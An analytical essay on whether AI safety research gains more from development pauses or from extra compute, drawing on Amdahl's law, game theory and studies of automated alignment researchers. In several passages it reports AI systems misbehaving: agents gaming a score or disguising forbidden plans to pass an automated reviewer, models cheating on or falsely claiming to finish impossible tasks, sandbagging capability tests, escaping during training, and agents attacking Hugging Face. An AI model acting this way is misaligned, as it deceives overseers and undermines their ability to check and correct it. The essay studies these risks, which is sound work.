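If a research project takes 24 months and half of the work is serial, fourfold resources cut the other 12 months to 3. The project then takes 15 months, a speed-up of 1.6 times. A hundredfold increase cuts the total to just over 12 months, but no increase can cut it below 12, so the speed-up can never exceed 2 times. If only a fifth of the work were serial, fourfold resources would give a speed-up of 2.5 times, and the maximum would be 5. If four fifths were serial, the maximum would be 1.25.

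If the dangerous model were ten months away, no number of chips would be enough to finish the half-serial project in time. A 14-month pause would be enough without extra resources, as would a 5-month pause with four times the resources.

"Resources" here means both people and chips, and adding only chips speeds up a project less. If half of the project is serial, and researchers' working hours limit half of the remainder, then four times the compute speeds up only a quarter of the project, making the whole project 1.23 times as fast. But Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. A team with four times as many chips usually runs larger experiments that it previously lacked the compute for, rather than repeating its old ones faster, and these larger experiments may be worth more than the months saved.

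### Which alignment research is serial

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this distinction to alignment research in *a note about differential technological development* (2022). He was responding to researchers who defended their capabilities work by arguing that it advanced alignment more than capabilities.

Soares imagined that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, which adding people can't shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have barely enough time to finish. If it arrives in 24 years, they fail, even if the faster progress helped them complete all 900 parallel years. Soares made up the numbers, but a compute pledge could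 fail in the same way, by speeding up the parallel work when the 25-year strands determine how long the research takes.

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying an artificial mind that already exists. With good enough tools, many people could each examine a different part of how it thinks. Theory is his clearest example of serial work. Einstein needed years to reach general relativity, and Soares doubts that more people could have made up for that time. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which only a later generation is free enough to discard. If alignment needs three rounds of such correction, he argues, researchers could hardly complete them in five years, however large the field. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave.

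Extra compute can speed up long training experiments only in part. A team that wants to know whether a safeguard survives further training can test twenty versions at once if it has enough chips, but it needs the results before it can design the next round. More chips also shorten a single run only up to a point, because each update to the model's parameters builds on the previous one. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that the time experiments take would hold back progress even if research labour were abundant. They also expected better experimental design and smaller tests to save some of that time, and suggested that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. They were discussing AI research in general, and their range is too wide to tell much about how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

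Peer criticism also takes time, because each step depends on the one before. Researchers have to publish a result before others can try to reproduce it, and someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it. More reviewers and chips help, because many groups can check many results at once, but a method that needs three rounds of criticism still has to go through them in order.

How quickly a field can train new staff depends on how many people can teach them. Suppose a field has 100 experienced alignment researchers, each of whom can train one newcomer a year. It can have 200 after one year and 400 after two, and more compute does not change that. A company can speed this up by moving experienced engineers over from capabilities research, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but those engineers still have to learn the skills specific to safety work.

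A commenter on Soares's post made the good objection that his examples all come from mathematics or theory, which are almost uniquely serial, while engineering can speed up greatly when a country devotes large resources to it in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, but that many engineers can help once someone has worked out how to approach it. Another commenter suggested that researchers may never need a complete theory, because rough methods for aligning the next generation of models might be enough if those models then helped to align the generation after.

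The objection has become stronger since 2022, because much of companies' alignment work now consists of experiments on real models, which by Soares's own rule are easier to do in parallel. But the testers who could not judge Astra did not know what experiment would have given them an answer, and working that out looks more like theory.

The serial argument also weakens the case for short pauses. If AGI is three years away, a one-year pause gives researchers exactly enough time for a four-year sequence of alignment work, but leaves them 21 years short if the sequence takes 25. Amodei's confidence in an extra year or two therefore makes sense only if he thinks the remaining serial work is fairly short, in which case extra compute may also speed up more of the work. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which fits a long sequence better, so he calls for international agreement.

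### Evidence on how much compute matters

Which proposal is better depends largely on the exponent a, and the best evidence on a is about capabilities research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers and vice versa. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster or would run short of compute for experiments.

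Economists call the estimated quantity the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other. If it is below 1, adding one input is of limited use without more of the other. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs buses and drivers.

When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will use more compute per employee if the work allows it. Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did this between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers can replace each other quite easily.

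Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption by counting the near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its total research compute. They did this because researchers need to test many ideas on models close to frontier size, and each test takes more compute as frontier models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, adding only researchers or only experiments achieves nothing.

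The second version has a consequence for pauses that Whitfill and Wu do not discuss. While frontier models keep getting larger, a safety team needs more compute every year just to run the same number of experiments on current models. A pause in training larger models would stop that increase, so the team could run more experiments on its existing chips than it could if models kept growing.

Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of a company's training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Their staff numbers also include operations and product teams. When they calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to below 1, at 0.89, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

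The elasticity allows a rough calculation, though it is not the same as a. Suppose a safety team's compute and staff are in balance and matter equally, and its compute then rises fourfold while its staff stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, the team would work about 2.3 times as fast. With 0.7 it would work 1.8 times as fast, and with zero it would work no faster. The 0.7 figure is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses as a comparison for lack of a good figure for AI research.

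Over 24 months, a speed-up of 1.8 is worth about 20 extra months. So if safety research resembled manufacturing in this respect, fourfold compute would easily beat a one-year pause. The pause would come out ahead only if the elasticity were below about 0.43. The claim that researchers, not chips, are the scarce input therefore has to take a quite extreme form before it favours a one-year pause over so large an increase in compute.

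The need to do some work in sequence could reverse this result. Whitfill and Wu's equations include a penalty for doing research in parallel, which makes progress grow more slowly than total research effort. If the penalty reduced each speed-up to its square root, the fourfold increase would be worth only about 8 to 12 months at elasticities between 0.7 and 2.58. Whitfill and Wu have not yet estimated the penalty but plan to, and they also hope to run randomised trials. For the choice between time and compute, the penalty matters at least as much as the elasticity they did estimate.

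Later work has not settled the question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier AI research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if AI systems can do only some of the research, compute for running them loses value as it outgrows the human staff who do the rest, a limit that would apply to safety teams as well.

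Safety researchers name different limits on their work. Leike said that his team at OpenAI had struggled for compute. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow. Soares would say that the field lacks the right concepts. They may all be right about different work, in which case the exponent a varies a great deal between projects. Leike's team had hired people to run experiments and then could not get the chips, so a was probably high for that team. It is probably close to zero for someone trying to work out what it would mean for a superintelligent system to be aligned.

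Capability progress seems to depend heavily on compute. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, estimates that a company with a tenth of the R&D compute would advance about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. One important input, how much research speeds up with more compute for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers, so the estimate partly reflects their opinions.

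A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute implies that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.78. If the same exponent held for small cuts, a company could raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to 24%, take all the added compute from capabilities research, and reach the dangerous model after about 28 months instead of 24. Its safety team would have four times the compute and four more months, but its rivals would not slow down.

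*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows. It projects that this slowdown would delay systems that can complete month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The projection assumes that AI systems do not start improving their own software at a runaway pace, the scenario that worries Amodei most.

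### When compute is worth more

More compute is the better choice for a team that is short of it. A researcher who waits two weeks to run each one-day experiment spends most of the year in the queue, and extra chips end that delay at once. With a pause, the same researcher would spend another year waiting unless the company also moved chips over from its capabilities work.

Extra compute also compares better with a pause when the danger is far away. With ten years left, a fourfold increase in compute is worth about five extra years even at a = 0.3, and few proposed pauses would add that much time. This assumes that the company keeps its pledge for all ten years and that the team can still use the chips well near the end.

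A pause by one company may be too short to matter. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety work. Adding one month to 24 increases safety progress by about 4%. At a = 0.3, a company could match that by giving its safety team 15% more compute, without holding back any model. Even at a = 0.1, 50% more compute would be enough.

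Waiting also carries risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a model of a given ability in the world, which accumulates month by month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes the risk of moving to a stronger model while it lasts, but existing models can still cause harm, and a slowdown keeps each model at the frontier for longer. Extra compute could help researchers protect against those models sooner. This matters most if the models already in use are dangerous, whereas waiting adds little risk if nearly all the danger lies in the next model.

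The value of compute would rise most if AI systems could do alignment research themselves. The exponent might then rise towards 1 for work that many copies can do at once. It would rise much less for an experiment that takes three months to run, because a thousand automated researchers would wait as long for the result as ten people would.

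## Whether safety research can advance while models stand still

A pause would give safety researchers more time, but they would have to work with the models that existed when it began. How useful that time would be depends on how much alignment research requires more capable models, both as experimental subjects and, increasingly, as researchers.

### Models to experiment on

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would stall alignment research. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, she reasoned, so developers have to observe how it behaves, correct it and observe it again. She thought a pause at the level of GPT-4 would break that loop because researchers could test their ideas only on models they could already align fairly well. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 becoming much better aligned. Because people can trick a well-meaning human assistant too,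 she considered jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into giving harmful answers, a weakness in robustness rather than alignment.

She regarded the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as effectively a pause, and used them as her historical evidence. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. By her account they achieved very little, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She thought some of the theory did harm because it spread misleading ideas that nobody could refute by experiment. She expected the same to happen in a new pause.

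The comparison is flawed because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep every model that developers had already built. Belrose's own examples of progress also include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers tried on video games and simulated robots in 2017, three years before GPT-3. But they needed capable language models to find out how much it could do, so the example still supports her claim about testing.

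Others thought the models of 2023 were already worth years of study. *We're not ready* argues that researchers could learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of that year, which its author had not believed a few years earlier. The essay also warns that a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, might make a model capable of causing a catastrophe. If both claims were right, a pause would have hindered alignment research less than Belrose supposed, and continuing would have been riskier.

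Later events partly support each side. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any user tricking them into it, so the attack was more than a failure of robustness. But if Amodei is right that the models of 2023 could hardly act on their own, researchers could have learned a good deal about GPT-4 during a pause that year but would have had no such behaviour to study. This is now the problem that worries developers most.

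Advocates of a pause also reply that theory has never received much effort, so the failure of a few small groups is weak evidence of what a larger field could do. That may be true, but it supports a long pause more than a short one. Soares, who values theory highly, thinks that correcting a field's basic concepts takes many years however many people work on it.

A third reply is that developers can end a pause that proves useless. They would have lost some months, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model that has copied itself onto other people's computers. This is a good reason to try a pause when the next model might be dangerous. It is a weaker reason when the danger is several models away, because a government that has stopped an industry for no benefit will probably be slower to do it again. Somebody would also have to decide when the research had stopped making progress, and safety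 researchers rarely agree on what counts as progress.

Belrose also argued that much of the work that makes models better behaved makes them more useful, so a rule against capabilities research could stop alignment research by accident. The 2023 open letter tried to avoid this by exempting work on the alignment and accuracy of existing systems. A pause that banned all experiments on large models would stop any alignment research that depends on them. Compute pledges face the same overlap between alignment and capabilities research.

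### Models that do the research

AI systems may soon do most safety research, and chips would then be used to run automated researchers as well as experiments. A pause before that point would give human researchers, who are few, more time, but it would delay the automated ones. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has argued against pausing early on these grounds.

In a hypothetical one-year pause, 100 human researchers would do 100 person-years of work. Ten thousand automated researchers of the same ability would do about 190 person-years in a week. A company that had to choose would then do better to have all those automated researchers spend one later week on safety than to stop for a year now.

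Early research may also go out of date. An engineer who could study only the propeller planes of the 1940s would learn little about making a modern jet engine more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. A method finished one generation before the dangerous model would have a 75% chance of still working, while one finished three generations before would have a 42% chance. Researchers could improve these odds by retesting and repairing the method at each generation.

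Kwa listed five ways in which he could be wrong:

- An early pause might cost little.
- AI systems might become seriously dangerous before they speed up research much.
- People might have to go on doing safety research, because its results are harder to check, even after AI systems take over capabilities research.
- The heads of AI companies might manage safety research well because their experience with capabilities carries over, in which case it would matter less who controlled the compute.
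- Pausing indefinitely might become easy once everyone could see the danger.

He thought the evidence had mostly ruled out the second possibility. Critics replied that the harmlessness of existing models is no evidence of whether a future model able to double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence would be harmless. Such a model would have to understand how developers train, test and monitor AI, and it would need the same knowledge to get around those safeguards.

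Kwa answered that models were getting better at programming and mathematics faster than their behaviour was getting worse. He thought they would become dangerous first only if both their misbehaviour and their ability to secretly sabotage work jumped suddenly. He admitted that this was uncertain because researchers lack good tests of alignment. He would change his mind if AI systems stopped improving in research taste, the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

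He wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face. One serious incident does not establish a trend, but it makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to research taste. Both tested what automated researchers can do, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could repair known faults in other models. The ten faults they chose included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

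For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up before it had any results, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip, and post the score where the other four could read it. The rules barred agents from using benchmark questions as training data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

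The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. It combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method had to improve results on every one to score above zero. Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents, and on it the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Methods also remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better than the untrained model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

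Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Comparing the human ideas with each agent's first attempt would have shown more about whose ideas were better. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28 in the study. The study is good evidence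 that agents can search through many methods quickly and cheaply, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

The search needed little compute. The agents produced 1,601 methods, so at half an hour each the training came to about 800 chip-hours. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an advanced chip, that is around $2,000, not counting the cost of running the agents and scoring their work. For research of this kind, a frontier company needs a capable model to do the work and good benchmarks to judge it, but not a pledge of 20% of its compute.

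This research does not need new models to experiment on either, at least for these faults. The small models had roughly two to seven billion parameters, and any seriously proposed pause would have left them available. The study counts against Belrose here, because it found plenty of measurable misbehaviour in weak models and ways to reduce it that carried over to somewhat stronger ones. It also supports Kwa's view, because a recent frontier model did the research.

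Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and found no detectable difference in scores. But every run began from the published work of human researchers. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach that built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though the researchers ran each version only once. So agents may no longer need advice on faults that people have studied for years, but these results are little evidence either way about faults that nobody has studied.

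In a trial closer to what a company would do in practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of the more than 50 solutions it tried used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a behavioural audit, most of the way to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score.

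A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method. However, Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

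The most important limit is that the agents had a score to improve. They have no such score when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Some harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take days instead of 30 minutes, and a team could no longer try 150 methods in a weekend. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

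### Automated researchers without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that had no benchmark. Each was the central question of a paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

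An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could tell whether the agent had made progress.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering almost without help, including literature searches, repairs to faulty computing environments and hundreds of experiments. They had also started from ideas much like the authors' own, but they lacked judgment about what to do next. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within ten hours and settled for a negative result. Neither agent used half its budget, and the one working on personas stopped exploring after five of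 its planned 42 hours.

The agents had access to AI reviewers, whose reviews were mostly negative. Over fifteen rounds, the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to rethink the experiment, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. This was partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally serious.

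Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings, so these were probably not specific to one model. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better. Nine of their 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic.

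Claude Opus 4.8 therefore beat experienced researchers at one kind of research and failed at another within the same few months. The experiments differed in several ways. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, worked in teams and could try a new method every hour or so. But the most plausible explanation is that the first kind of research had a score. An agent that can measure its progress can make up for mediocre judgment with many attempts. Otherwise it has to recognise a good idea when it has one. Kirgis and colleagues have shown that research taste was poor in mid-2026, but it may still be improving, and changing Kwa's mind would also take evidence that it isn't.

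### Why people may remain the slow step

Research results have to be checked. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks for most of this, but Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who could spend days on each review, so they could study only two papers. If automated researchers produced thousands of papers that needed this kind of review, the number of people able to judge them would limit how fast the field could advance.

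In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute explain why it is hard to hand this checking over to AI as well, even if the automated researchers are not secretly trying to sabotage the research. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success. Others, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, have no clear test, but people judge them well anyway. The worrying tasks have no clear test, and people tend to misjudge them. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely but wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

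Physicists eventually corrected their mistake through further experiments. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the decisive experiment would be to release a powerful model and see whether it did something catastrophic. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful model. An AI system that has learned from human judgments will tend to share the errors in them.

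Combining many results is harder still. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is secretly working against its developers, and ten studies each halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the studies are uninformative if it is wrong. The probability is then about 5%, or fifty times as high, even though each study was sound given that assumption. Automated researchers are especially likely to share assumptions because they may all be copies of one model.

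Bowkis and colleagues expect automated researchers' errors to be harder to spot than human errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that would not occur to a human researcher, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Current systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases.

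These problems get worse as the number of methods grows. One 48-hour run in Chen and colleagues' study produced about 150 methods. Reading them at an hour each would take one person almost four working weeks. With four times as many chips, the agents could produce 600 methods in the same time, which would take 15 weeks to read. Checking would then be the serial part of the work, which extra compute cannot shorten.

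People can inspect a sample instead of reading everything, or look only at the methods that win, as Chen and colleagues largely did. AI reviewers can also discard the obvious failures, although Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether theirs recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a claim until a person has only one small point to settle. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions would be enough, because the small points may need expert judgment and nobody has a good method for combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

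Researchers can work on these problems without a more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts would use AI to judge questions that normally only experts can answer, and experts would mark the results. Both can use existing models, though the first also needs time from people who understand the research. Better checking would make later automated research more trustworthy, so this work is among the most promising uses of a pause.

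### Time for automated researchers

Carlsmith expects time to matter even if AI systems do most of the alignment research. At each stage, somebody has to learn how to make the next generation of models safe before developers build it. Using AI systems for this work helps only if they finish it before then.

The same AI systems can also work on capabilities. Suppose automation makes both kinds of research ten times as fast. A safety project that would have taken 24 months now takes 2.4, but the dangerous model that was 24 months away also arrives in 2.4, so the safety team is no better off. If the company stops capabilities research for one month while the automated safety researchers carry on, they do work in that month that would previously have taken ten. Automation therefore makes each month of a pause more valuable, provided the models already exist and people can check the work fast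 enough.

Capabilities research may well speed up more than safety research because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, its goals are generally easier to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents did best when goals were easy to measure. But safety research could instead speed up more, because many of its experiments take minutes or hours, while developers testing whether a model can do a month's work may have to wait while it tries. Safety research would lose this advantage on any fault that appears only over days of work, and Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may be of this kind.

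Kwa's argument is mostly about when to pause. If AI systems will do the best safety research, a pause should come when those systems are available, and it should allow their use for that research. Carlsmith regards safety research by AI systems as the main purpose of restraint. Some advocates of a longer halt disagree because they fear that experiments on powerful models will lead to new capabilities. They would instead use the time to improve human researchers' abilities, or give up on advanced AI altogether.

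### Early and late pauses

Davidson guesses that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI can help a great deal with the problems at hand, so he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. His guess concerns problems where AI could speed up the work enormously, so it probably does not hold for work that depends on slow experiments or human checking. He also concedes that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.

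If a late pause would do ten times as much good as an early one, it is the better choice as long as its chance of happening in time is more than a tenth of the early pause's chance. If it would do only twice as much good, perhaps because safety research can go no faster than people can check it, its chance must be more than half the early pause's. Waiting lowers that chance because a dangerous model may arrive before anyone expects it, and because companies will be more reluctant to stop as their models earn more money.

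In theory, the best time to pause is just before the first dangerous model, when researchers have the help of the most capable models that are still safe. Nobody knows how to recognise that moment. The testers who examined OpenAI's Astra could not determine whether it was safe, and a model that deliberately did badly on capability tests would seem less dangerous than it was. A model could also escape during training, before a rule based on tests had any effect. Trying to pause at the last safe moment therefore carries a serious risk of missing it.

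An early pause is safer in this respect, and it suits work that does not depend on the newest models. Companies could strengthen information security, since most of the improvements would also protect later models, and they could train more people to check automated research. Carlsmith gives a different reason to pause early. A pause keeps the world at its current level of AI for longer, and if that level already helps people make biological weapons, each year of waiting is more dangerous than it would be at a lower level.

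For alignment methods, the evidence favours a later pause, because current methods may not carry over to much stronger models and AI systems already find many methods faster than people do. The choice was also less stark by late 2026 than in 2023, because models could do useful safety research on well-understood faults and developers were no longer sure that the next generation would be safe. A pause then would have left safety teams with automated researchers that could work towards a measurable score, but not ones with good judgment.

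Carlsmith prefers repeated checks to relying entirely on one date. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability and stop for as long as that takes. An early stop could make later ones easier if it produced better tests and people who knew how to run them. It could also make later ones harder if the public saw no results.

Anthropic's promise to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days is a very small example of a repeated pause. If the safety team can use the new model during that time, an automated researcher could complete five consecutive runs, each as long as Claude Sonnet 5's. Human researchers would have the same two weeks to judge whether the results are reliable.

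## Why developers and governments find it hard to stop together

Anthropic could promise its 14-day wait on its own, because a company seldom loses its position in two weeks. But if one company stops for a year while its rivals carry on, they overtake it and build the dangerous model anyway. Countries face the same problem, and no higher authority can impose a rule on them.

### How long one company can stop

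If the leading company pauses alone, it can delay the first dangerous model by at most the length of its lead. Suppose the leader would build such a model in month 24 and its nearest rival would build one in month 28. If the leader stops for four months, nobody has a dangerous model before month 28. Stopping for a year gains no more time, because the rival still builds its model in month 28.

Under the simple formula used earlier, adding four months to 24 would increase safety progress by about 17%. With a compute exponent of 0.3, the company could get the same gain from about two thirds more safety compute. The extra months would make the rival's model safer only if the leader's safety team found something useful and the rival adopted it.

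A lead can give a company less time than it appears to. If AI systems double a rival's speed of research, the rival closes a four-month gap in two months. A company also has to race to get a lead, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Carlsmith warns that if everyone is racing, even to gain time to spend later, the leader may not gain much time.

A company that stops for longer than its lead over competitors drops out of the race. Carlsmith suggests that a company might still stop because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else is going to, but its investors would be hard to persuade. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft filing for a possible share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and buyers will probably expect the company to stay near the frontier.

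Amodei's reasons for rejecting an open-ended pause go beyond his own company's position. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the world would lose the benefits, and that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Delay matters to him personally. He wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

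Mowshowitz finds the argument about authoritarian states weak because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. The argument also applies only to a pause that leaves those states out. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. He presumes the answer is no. The case against a pause would then rest on the lost benefits and on the belief that careful developers can manage the danger. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would notice if it stopped being true.

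### When rivals have a reason to restrain themselves

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it. Carlsmith thinks the comparison can make the race look more hopeless than it is.

He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If country A builds it and country B does not, A expects a 50% chance of human extinction. If B builds it first, A expects 60%. If neither rushes, both have time for safety work and the eventual risk falls to 10%.

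Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on the outcomes in which people survive, so the values here are invented. In this example, A values a world order led by itself at 1, one led by B at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows what each combination is worth to A.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
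| A rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If B holds back, A can hold back too and get a 90% chance of a world worth 0.75, for an expected value of 0.675. Rushing would give A a 50% chance of a world worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5, so A has no reason to break the agreement even if nobody enforces it. If B rushes, holding back gives A a 40% chance of a world worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. Rushing gives A an even chance of finishing first, worth 0.5, or second, worth 0.2, which averages 0.35, so A rushes too.

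If B sees the situation the same way, with the roles reversed, mutual restraint and a race are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each hunter stays at his post if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise leaves to chase a hare.

The outcome then depends on trust. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to do so. Carlsmith points out that predictions can be self-fulfilling in such a game, since a government that announces its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a reason to rush. Trust is harder with more players. If eight other developers are each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all eight do is only 43%.

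The result also depends on how dangerous the countries think AI is. If A puts the extinction risk at 25% when it builds first and 35% when B does, rushing alone is worth 0.75 to A, more than the 0.675 from mutual restraint. A mutual race is worth only 0.54, so both countries would still prefer an agreement, but each would gain by breaking it. The agreement would need enforcement because this is a true prisoner's dilemma.

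A government that thinks the risk is 5% no matter who builds superintelligence or how slowly has no reason to want an agreement, because it values mutual restraint and a mutual race equally, at 0.71, and rushing alone at 0.95. If it also dislikes waiting for the benefits, it will refuse even an agreement that its rival would keep. Hostility can have a similar effect even when governments agree about the danger. With Carlsmith's original risks, if A considers a world led by B as bad as extinction and a shared world worth half as much as one it leads, then mutual restraint is worth 0.45 to A and rushing alone 0.5.

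US President Donald Trump has talked as if he doubts the danger. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

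Higher estimates of the danger can make restraint the better choice even against a rival that rushes. Suppose both countries build superintelligence, and a failure by either one kills everybody. If the failures are independent, the chance of survival is 50% times 40%, or 20%. Joining the race is then worth 0.15 to A, less than the 0.2 it gets from staying out. Researchers could therefore do more for cooperation than diplomats can, if they produce evidence of danger that governments believe.

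### What the employees asked for

Many people inside the companies say they want a way out of the race. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both former leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

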